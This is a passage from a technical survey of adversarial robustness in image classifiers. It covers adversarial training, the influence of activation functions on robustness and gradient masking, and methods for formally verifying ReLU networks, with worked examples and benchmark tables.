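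With a small budget, the loss stays nearly linear and a single step works. A random start and other precautions can make it work with larger budgets. In the early RobustBench list, the single-step method of *Fast is better than free* has 43.21% robust accuracy on a fairly small ResNet-18, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' wider network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) notes that without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often leads to masked gradients. In its experiments, using more than ten steps brought no significant gain.

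### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, and their CIFAR-10 network paid for its robustness with clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about eight percentage points more. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this trade-off adjustable. Its loss is

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · max D(p(x + δ), p(x)).

Here p is the list of class probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they differ more. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images, and the second penalises changes in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct.

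Suppose the network is choosing between two classes and gives the correct one a probability of 90%, which an attack lowers to 60%. The prediction is still right, but the divergence is 0.31. With β = 5, the second term is 1.56, far more than the clean loss of 0.11. If the attack lowers the probability only to 85%, the second term is 0.06. A large β therefore strongly favours networks whose output changes very little under attack.

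Gowal and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255. TRADES raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74%. They also tested MART, a related loss, and found that it can mask gradients. One of their MART networks had 71.08% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% under stronger attacks.

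Increasing the trade-off parameter does not always increase robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), raising a similar parameter lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy on two ResNets, as expected. But in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), raising β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without steadily improving robust accuracy. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% for β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%.

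### Robust overfitting and more data

Running ordinary training for longer rarely does much harm, but in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. It also occurs with strong multi-step attacks, so it is a different problem from the sudden collapse of single-step training.

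The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on separate validation images was highest. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that this early stopping alone improves robustness about as much as TRADES. In the early RobustBench list, their network has 53.42% robust accuracy and the original TRADES network has 53.08%. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping with both methods and still found TRADES slightly better.

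Adding training images is a more effective remedy. Gowal and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from a large web collection and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Training with these pictures raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% and clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%, whereas TRADES could not improve both at once.

Researchers later replaced web pictures with generated ones. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, can produce as many pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 as the trainer wants. Wu and colleagues tested a vision transformer against a 40-step PGD attack. Trained on the original pictures alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. When nine tenths of the training pictures were generated, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%.

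This weakens the idea that fragile features in the data impose a tight limit on robustness. The generated images come from a model of the same kind of data, so they probably still contain the fragile features, yet the network relies on those features much less.

### How far scale can go

Network size matters as well. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks, when trained against PGD, gave up and put every image in the same class, although ordinary training made them accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues turned such observations into a formula. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality and fitted the resulting loss with

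A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pictures. The constants B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. With good pictures, the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many pictures.

A network trained according to these rules on 300 million generated pictures reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record. The formula also predicted a ceiling near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network, which took just over 10²¹.

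In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label described it poorly even to a person. Some of the remaining errors therefore occur because the budget allows changes that alter the true class of a 32 × 32 pixel picture. But the ceiling was extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude for one family of networks, so its exact height is very uncertain.

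Wu and colleagues have since passed the record with a different architecture, the vision transformer. Their largest model has 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They trained it for 10,000 epochs, each the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, which takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of specialised chips at the speed they report.

| Source | Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
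|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | wide ResNet | ReLU | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | SiLU | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | SiLU | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | ViT-L/2 | GELU, as is standard for this design | 95.76% | 74.97% |

All four rows are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Bunzel's compilation gives a higher figure, 75.28%, but it appears to belong to a model that Croce and colleagues have since listed at 73.10%. A stronger attack could also lower the 74.97%.

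None of the recent leading models uses ReLU. They are also larger than the 2017 model and were trained on far more data, so the table can't show how much the activation function contributed.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy is lower even though the perturbation budget is only half as large, at 4/255. The best model in Reznik and colleagues' comparison, the GELU transformer Swin-L, reached 62.3%. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about three points either way, and larger networks may do better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls adversarial training notoriously resource-intensive. It takes the most resources on large photographs, so few groups can run those experiments.

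### Clean accuracy in robots

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has nearly disappeared when training uses enough generated data. Wu and colleagues reached 95.76%, more than Mądry and colleagues' architecture achieved without any defence, although the best undefended classifiers are now close to 100%. The loss is much larger where data are scarce.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 networks for three robot tasks. In one task, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the road's curvature from camera images. Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the networks trained with the larger attack budgets could drive safely, even without an attack.

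Another task was to recognise three hand gestures from about 2,000 pictures. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained with increasing budgets, given on the 0-to-255 scale. Robust accuracy is measured on held-out pictures from the original collection, under attacks with a budget of 8, and clean accuracy is measured on newly collected pictures.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
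|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |

Lechner and colleagues estimated that the robot needs about 90% accuracy to work acceptably, which only the undefended network reaches. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy is still an order of magnitude larger than the improvements from newer training methods.

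The paper's best result is more encouraging. A large vision transformer, trained with a budget of 8 and a method that also perturbs the weights, had 88.9% clean and 89.7% robust accuracy. Without adversarial training, the same transformer had 85.9% and 20.8%. The robust figures are probably too high, because the attack was a simple iterated sign method much like the one used in training. But the clean figures don't depend on the attack, and they show that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy varies greatly with the network.

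### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Under an l-infinity budget, the worst-case loss depends on the sum of the absolute slopes of the network's score with respect to its inputs. Suppose one network has a slope of 1 for a single pixel value and 0 for the rest, while another has a slope of 1/3,072 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Both sums are 1, so l-infinity training penalises both networks equally. But the first network's gradient has a Euclidean length of 1 and the second's only 0.018, so an l2 attacker can shift the first network's score 55 times as much.

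Attacks with a larger budget than the one used in training are a problem too. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's budget was slightly larger.

Natural disturbances can do more harm to an adversarially trained network than to an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps when averaged over many kinds of disturbance, but fog is common on roads. In driving experiments by Lechner and colleagues, adversarial training also made the cars crash more often in autumn and at night, conditions that were missing from the training data.

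Stickers on road signs are also outside the usual perturbation budget. One can train against them by including them in the inner maximisation, but only after anticipating this kind of attack.

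## Capping ReLU or replacing it with a smooth function

The leading adversarially trained models differ from older ReLU networks in more than their activation function, so researchers have isolated its effect by training otherwise identical networks with different activation functions. Some of these functions cap ReLU so that no unit's output can grow too large, and others smooth the kink at zero.

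### Capped ReLU

A capped ReLU outputs min(max(0, z), β), where β is the cap. Its slope is 1 between 0 and β and 0 elsewhere. *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?* (Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas, 2023) argues that ReLU lets small perturbations grow from layer to layer, and that a cap stops this growth.

One study attacked small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and compared the hidden layers' outputs for original and altered digits. Low caps made the difference much smaller, especially in the capped layer. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a unit capped at 0.01 can't change by more than 0.01 however the input changes, and the next layer can compensate for small outputs with large weights.

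The accuracy figures look more impressive. The table covers networks with two hidden layers and a cap on the second. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. It and projected gradient descent (PGD) both had an l-infinity budget of 0.1. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no budget and searches for the smallest l2 change that works.

| Cap | Adversarial training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
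|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 98.49% | 41.77% | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| 1 | no | 98.46% | 41.24% | 7.45% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | no | 98.06% | 68.04% | 39.79% | 5.56% |
| 0.01 | no | 97.88% | 92.37% | 89.61% | 8.07% |
| none | with PGD | 98.67% | 91.85% | 86.74% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | with PGD | 96.55% | 89.21% | 95.43% | 8.00% |

Capping ReLU's output at 1 doesn't help, but capping it at 0.01 appears to protect the network better than adversarial training does, while barely reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

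### Signs of gradient masking

A cap as low as 0.01 leaves very little slope for a gradient attack to follow. If the weighted sums in a layer follow a standard normal distribution, only 0.4% of them lie between 0 and 0.01, where the unit has a slope. In a layer of 196 units, a size that Sooksatra and colleagues used, fewer than one unit on average passes on any gradient, and 46% of the time none does. When none does, the attack has no direction to follow, although a larger step could still switch many units from 0 to 0.01 or back.

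The results are consistent with gradient masking. An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a different digit. Such an attack succeeds on every digit when the network has no cap and no adversarial training, but with a cap of 0.01 it fails on 8%. Sooksatra and colleagues counted this as added robustness, whereas Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of unlimited attacks as a symptom of gradient masking. After adversarial training with PGD, the capped network is also more accurate against ten steps of PGD (95.43%) than against one step of the weaker attack (89.21%). A working iterative attack should do at least as much harm as a single step under the same limit.

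Two further experiments by Sooksatra and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the first, they ran PGD until the gradient became zero and treated a short distance to that point as a sign of robustness, because a gradient attack can't continue from there. This distance comes close to measuring gradient masking. In the second, they computed how sensitive the network's scores were to each pixel of a handwritten 5. Total sensitivity fell from 26.2 without a cap to 7.4 with a cap of 1 and to 0.0 with caps of 0.1 and 0.01. One would expect a total of zero if every unit in the capped layer were on a flat part of the function.

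A gradient-free method such as Square Attack would be a better test. An attacker could also compute the gradient as if there were no cap, which has defeated many defences that mask gradients. Some of the protection may be real, but Sooksatra and colleagues report neither test, so we can't tell from their figures how much.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the cap's value matters in itself. A unit capped at 0.01 computes the same function as a unit capped at 1 whose incoming weights are 100 times as large and whose outgoing weights are a hundredth as large. Lowering the cap therefore affects only which functions training reaches, not which ones the network can represent. Sooksatra and colleagues rejected sigmoid and tanh units because training can stretch them by changing the weights, but training can stretch a capped ReLU in the same way.

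Sooksatra and colleagues also concluded that static caps don't suit larger datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The cap adds a second flat stretch to the function, and in a large network the training gradients vanish there, as they did in older sigmoid networks. Even on MNIST, networks with very low caps underfitted the data. They expected less trouble in convolutional layers, which have fewer weights per unit.

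### ReLU6 on ImageNet

A higher cap avoids the training problem. ReLU6, which inspired the MNIST study, has a cap of 6. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already tried ReLU6 on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), using Inception v3, a large convolutional network. They trained on images from a one-step attack and tested with two iterative attacks. One moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and the other raises the loss. The table gives the attack budgets in brightness steps out of 255.

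| Activation function | Clean | Least likely class, budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Raising the loss, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5% | 30.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| ReLU6 | 77.7% | 39.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 31.2% |
| r/(1 + 0.1r²), where r = max(0, z) | 75.3% | 47.0% | 25.8% | 2.4% | 26.7% |
| tanh | 74.5% | 35.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% | 24.5% |

ReLU6 trained without difficulty and gained almost ten percentage points at the smallest budget, but the attack took only two or three steps there. At a budget of 16, where the attack took 20 steps, the advantage nearly disappeared. The function in the third row rises to a peak of 1.58 at z = 3.16 and then falls, so it suppresses strong responses more than ReLU6 does. It did best against one attack and worse than ReLU against the other. Kurakin and colleagues suggested such functions as an additional defence against iterative attacks,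 but gains that depend so much on the attack are weak evidence for that suggestion.

In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues made a rare comparison of undefended Inception v3 networks that differ mainly in their activation function, either ReLU or the exponential linear unit (ELU). ELU outputs z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z, so it has no kink. With a budget of 16, the attack towards the least likely class caused errors on 99% to 100% of the images for both functions. The one-step attack caused errors on 65% and 66% in two ReLU networks and on 70% in the ELU network. Of the successful one-step images made for one ReLU network, 56% fooled the other ReLU network and 58% fooled the ELU network. Removing the kink therefore does little by itself, and the case for smooth functions rests on what happens during adversarial training.

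### Why a kink could weaken adversarial training

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that ReLU makes adversarial training less effective because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Adversarial training depends on gradients both to generate the attack and to update the weights.

To see how a kink can mislead both, take a unit whose weighted sum is −0.01. Its ReLU slope is 0, so the gradient contains no trace of this unit, although a tiny change would switch it on. The softplus function

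(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αz))

is a smooth approximation of ReLU, with slope 1/(1 + e^(−αz)). For α = 10 the slope is 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at 0.01, so units close to the threshold on either side count about equally.

Xie and colleagues tested smooth replacements for ReLU in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained with one-step PGD and measured robust accuracy with 200-step PGD, limiting perturbations to 4/255 in both cases. At first they kept ReLU for computing the network's output and used the slope of softplus only when computing gradients.

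| Softplus slope used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| the attack during training | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks in this table are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, so the 3.9-point gain comes from better weights rather than a smoother function. This means a ReLU network can be more robust than adversarial training usually makes it.

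The softplus slope seems to help the attacker. Using it in the one-step attack on a ResNet-50 without adversarial training lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9%. It also improved the weight updates, reducing the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59.

Giving the ReLU network more computation during training recovered only part of the gain from a smooth function. Using two attack steps per update raised its robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. Xie and colleagues concluded that longer training can't make up for ReLU's poor gradients, but the drop might instead be robust overfitting, which is not specific to ReLU. They used early stopping to prevent such overfitting when they later trained large smooth networks for the same number of epochs.

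### Smooth functions on ImageNet

Replacing ReLU for the output as well as the gradients helped much more. The best replacement, SiLU (also called Swish), is z/(1 + e^(−z)), and it raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Softplus with α = 10 had the smallest gain among the smooth functions, reaching 38.7% robust accuracy. For comparison, a ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4%. Xie and colleagues' largest SiLU network, an EfficientNet-L1, had 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy.

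SiLU differs from ReLU in more than smoothness, since it also responds to negative inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative z, like ReLU, and

z − ln(αz + 1)/α

for positive z. Its slope starts from zero and rises continuously, and it reached 40.3%. Responses to negative inputs thus can't explain most of the improvement.

A second control varied the parameter α in ELU, which equals α(e^z − 1) for negative z. ELU is smooth at α = 1, but at α = 2 its slope drops abruptly from 2 to 1 at zero, a jump as large as ReLU's. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, almost exactly the result for ReLU. CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every α, lost only half a percentage point over the same range. This is the clearest evidence that the jump in slope itself reduces robustness, at least in this setting.

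Gradient masking probably doesn't explain SiLU's result. The SiLU network's robust accuracy levelled off as the attack became longer, from 43.7% after 10 steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, and the network failed completely at a budget of 16/255. If kinks do hinder gradient attacks, the test is more likely to have overestimated the ReLU network's robustness. Bai and colleagues also measured an improvement with AutoAttack when they replaced ReLU with GELU, which supports the result.

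Part of ReLU's disadvantage may come from training with a one-step attack, because a single step doesn't account for units that switch on along the way. If so, the disadvantage should shrink when training uses a stronger attack.

### Smaller and less consistent gains on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the advantage is smaller, and some smooth functions do worse than ReLU. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18, again with one attack step, and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse. The SiLU and ELU networks also had higher errors on the training images, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so they had trouble fitting the data.

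Gowal and colleagues trained a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, with ten attack steps. Replacing ReLU with SiLU improved robust accuracy by 0.8 points on the original CIFAR-10 images and by 1.13 points with the additional web pictures. Results varied by about a quarter of a point when they retrained the same ReLU network, so these gains are probably real. The ranking of the other functions changed when they added the web pictures, and they concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

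The figures from Gowal and colleagues also help explain the recent leaderboard. Their final SiLU model was about 7.5 points more robust than their ReLU baseline with the same kind of extra data, but SiLU alone contributed only about one of those points. They attributed the rest to TRADES, a larger network, averaging the weights over training steps, and a better mix of data.

Which activation function works best can depend on how the network is trained. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU in networks of many sizes, tuning the l2 weight penalty separately for each function. With standard training for 100 epochs, ReLU was better in most cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet. With 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging, SiLU was meaningfully better than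 ReLU on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues found that, to work well, smooth functions also needed the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation to be exempt from the weight penalty. Batch normalisation brings each channel's values to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by the scale and adds the shift. Huang and colleagues kept ReLU in their own robust network design.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) favours ReLU, but its test is weaker. The study compared eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with PGD. Most alternatives beat ReLU in either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it in both. Dang and colleagues recommended ReLU for training with a fixed learning rate, and preferred CELU for training on strong PGD examples.

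However, Dang and colleagues compared the functions using the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. According to Xie and colleagues, such an attack is weaker when it has to use ReLU's own gradient, so the test may make ReLU look more robust than it is. Dang and colleagues also added small random noise to the test images to disrupt the attack. Testing the networks with AutoAttack and without this noise would give a fairer ranking.

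### How sharply the function should bend

The mixed results might arise because some smooth functions bend more sharply than others. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested this idea in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. The second derivative is the rate at which a function's slope changes, so it is zero where the function is straight and large where it bends sharply.

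For softplus, write s for its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−αz)). The derivative of s is

αs(1 − s),

which is largest when s = 1/2, at z = 0. The peak is therefore α/4.

Swish with a parameter α is z·s. Differentiating once gives s + αz·s(1 − s), and differentiating again gives

2αs(1 − s) + α²z·s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

At z = 0 the first term has its maximum of α/2 and the second is zero. Everywhere else the second term is negative, because s is above 1/2 for positive z and below it for negative z, so the peak is α/2. Ordinary SiLU has α = 1, so its peak is 0.5. As α grows, both functions approach ReLU, whose peak is infinite because its slope changes all at once.

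Yu and colleagues varied α from 1 to 50 in softplus, Swish and a third family derived from Swish, and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, a range between SiLU and ReLU. For peaks below 15, the three families gave nearly the same results. The same range was best for two network sizes, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for three versions of adversarial training, including TRADES. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

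| Activation function | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Softplus with α = 28, whose second derivative peaks at 7, is still close to ReLU. Its slope rises from 10% to 90% of its full value over an interval 0.16 wide, compared with 4.4 for α = 1.

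Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the lead of about three points over ReLU is much larger than the variation between runs that Gowal and colleagues saw, and results at neighbouring settings are consistent. The exact limits of 4 and 10 are less certain.

But the peak isn't the only thing that matters. GELU and ELU have similar peaks but differ by 8.6 points. Xie and colleagues' ImageNet results don't follow the rule either. Softplus with α = 10 has a peak of 2.5, much closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 3.6 points better. SmoothReLU, which has a peak of α, beat ReLU by 7.3 points even though Xie and colleagues started training with α = 400. However, training could adjust α and may have lowered it.

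Yu and colleagues explain the best range by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Other work has linked flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, to better accuracy on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and the squared error ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to an incoming weight is

(a·ψ′(z)·x)² + (f − y)·a·ψ″(z)·x²,

where x is the input that the weight multiplies, a is the unit's outgoing weight, and ψ′ and ψ″ are the first and second derivatives of the activation function. A sharply bent function can make the last term large. In measurements on ResNet-18, the overall size of these second derivatives was smallest for peaks between 4 and 10.

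This supports the explanation only indirectly, because Yu and colleagues took the measurements on networks trained without adversarial examples. The formula is also inconclusive for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The last term therefore vanishes for almost every input.

Like the value of a cap, the peak depends on the scale of the weights. Swish with parameter α equals SiLU(αz)/α, so a SiLU network can compute everything that a network with α = 14 computes if its incoming weights are 14 times as large and its outgoing weights are 1/14 as large. The range from 4 to 10 must then reflect the weights' initial scale and the penalties that keep them small during training.

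This may also be why Huang and colleagues had to exempt the learned scale of batch normalisation from the weight penalty. The penalty pushes that scale towards zero, where SiLU is almost the straight line z/2, so the network loses much of its nonlinearity. ReLU, by contrast, keeps its shape at every scale. Training ordinary SiLU networks with the learned scales starting at 14 instead of the usual 1 could test this. If they matched the tuned Swish networks, robustness would depend less on the choice of smooth function than on the scale of its inputs.

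## Proving that a ReLU network withstands small perturbations

Piecewise linearity helps defenders as well as attackers. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the network has a finite number of cases and is affine in each. Checking every case determines whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. A failed attack can't establish this, because it may have missed a perturbation that works. A network with smooth activation functions can't be split into finitely many linear cases, so proofs for it have to rely on approximations from the start.

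### Deciding robustness case by case

Suppose an attacker may change each input of the toy network by up to 0.4. Around (2, 1), x1 lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and x2 between 0.6 and 1.4. The weighted sum x1 + x2 stays between 2.2 and 3.8, and x1 − x2 stays between 0.2 and 1.8. Both units therefore remain active, so f equals 2·x2 − 0.5 throughout this region. Its minimum is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is positive, and this proves that no permitted change flips the class.

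Around (1, 1.2), x1 + x2 lies between 1.4 and 3.0, but x1 − x2 lies between −1.0 and 0.6, so the second unit may be on or off. If it is off, f = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.9. If it is on, f = 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 1.1. The minimum is therefore 0.9, so this point is safe too.

A unit is stable if its weighted sum keeps the same sign under every permitted change, and unstable otherwise. Only unstable units need two cases, but n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

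In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units. It extends the simplex method, which solves systems of linear inequalities by adjusting one variable at a time. Reluplex gives each unit separate variables for its weighted sum z and its output y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z). It then repairs the violations one by one, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when repeated repairs fail.

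Mixed-integer programming leaves the case analysis to general-purpose optimisation software. For an unstable unit whose weighted sum lies between l and u, the program adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These inequalities force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. The software then searches for the smallest possible score. Singla and Feizi (2019) observed in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* that both approaches became too slow to be practical even for medium-sized networks.

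Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can then check the clause "a or b or c", because

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. Two more units can rule out values between 0 and 1, since max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero at both ends and positive in between. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve every puzzle made of such clauses quickly.

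This result concerns the worst case. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test set of 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the competing programs solved all of them.

### The aircraft networks

The standard test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the positions and motion of the aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if another aircraft is distant and much slower.

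Three hundred units have about 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations, yet Reluplex settled many of the questions. Its running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. The programs proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

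These networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can also divide the input range into small boxes and check each one. A photograph with 150,528 values would require far too many boxes, so image verifiers instead split the problem into cases by whether individual ReLU units are active or inactive.

### Cheaper bounds

A verifier doesn't always need the exact minimum. Any lower bound on the score proves robustness if it is above zero.

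Interval bounds take the least computation because they track only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and may deviate from them by up to r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and may deviate by up to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint of an interval with zero.

At (2, 1), intervals give a lower bound of 2.2 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. The first unit reaches its minimum only when x1 = 1.6, and the second reaches its maximum only when x1 = 2.4. No input satisfies both, but the intervals don't account for the units sharing their inputs.

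The triangle relaxation keeps this information. It leaves stable units exact and replaces each unstable one with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, the relaxed constraints enclose the smallest triangle that contains the bent ReLU line. Letting the binary variable s take any value from 0 to 1 in the mixed-integer program gives the same triangle. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the relaxed set contains everything the real network can do, so a positive score throughout it certifies the real network.

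For the unstable unit at (1, 1.2), l is −1.0 and u is 0.6, so its output is at most 0.375(x1 − x2 + 1). Substituting this into the score gives

f ≥ 0.625·x1 + 1.375·x2 − 0.875.

The right-hand side is 1.4 at (1, 1.2), and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.4 × (0.625 + 1.375) = 0.8. The relaxation therefore proves that f is at least 0.6.

| Point | Intervals | Triangle relaxation | True minimum |
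|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In a deep network these errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tighter relaxations exist but take more computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests one on networks with about 0.17 to 1.05 million parameters, which is small for image recognition.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with case analysis, and splits units only where the bounds are too weak:

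1. Compute a lower bound on the score. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
3. Bound each subproblem, discard those with a positive bound, and split the rest again.

If an attacker may change each input at (1, 1.2) by up to 0.7 instead of 0.4, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3, which is too low to prove that the point is safe. Splitting the second unit raises the bound to 0.3 with the unit off and 0.5 with it on, so one split completes the proof. Intervals alone certify this point for changes below 0.475, and the triangle relaxation certifies it for changes below 0.6. With the split, the proof works for every change below 0.85, the true distance to the boundary.

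The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, passes linear bounds like the one above backwards through the network on a graphics processor. ReLU lies above every line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, so the program can choose the slope of the lower bound for each unstable unit. It adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound, and it builds the on-off decisions from branching into the bounds.

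The competition compared 13 programs on 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on several test sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
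| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

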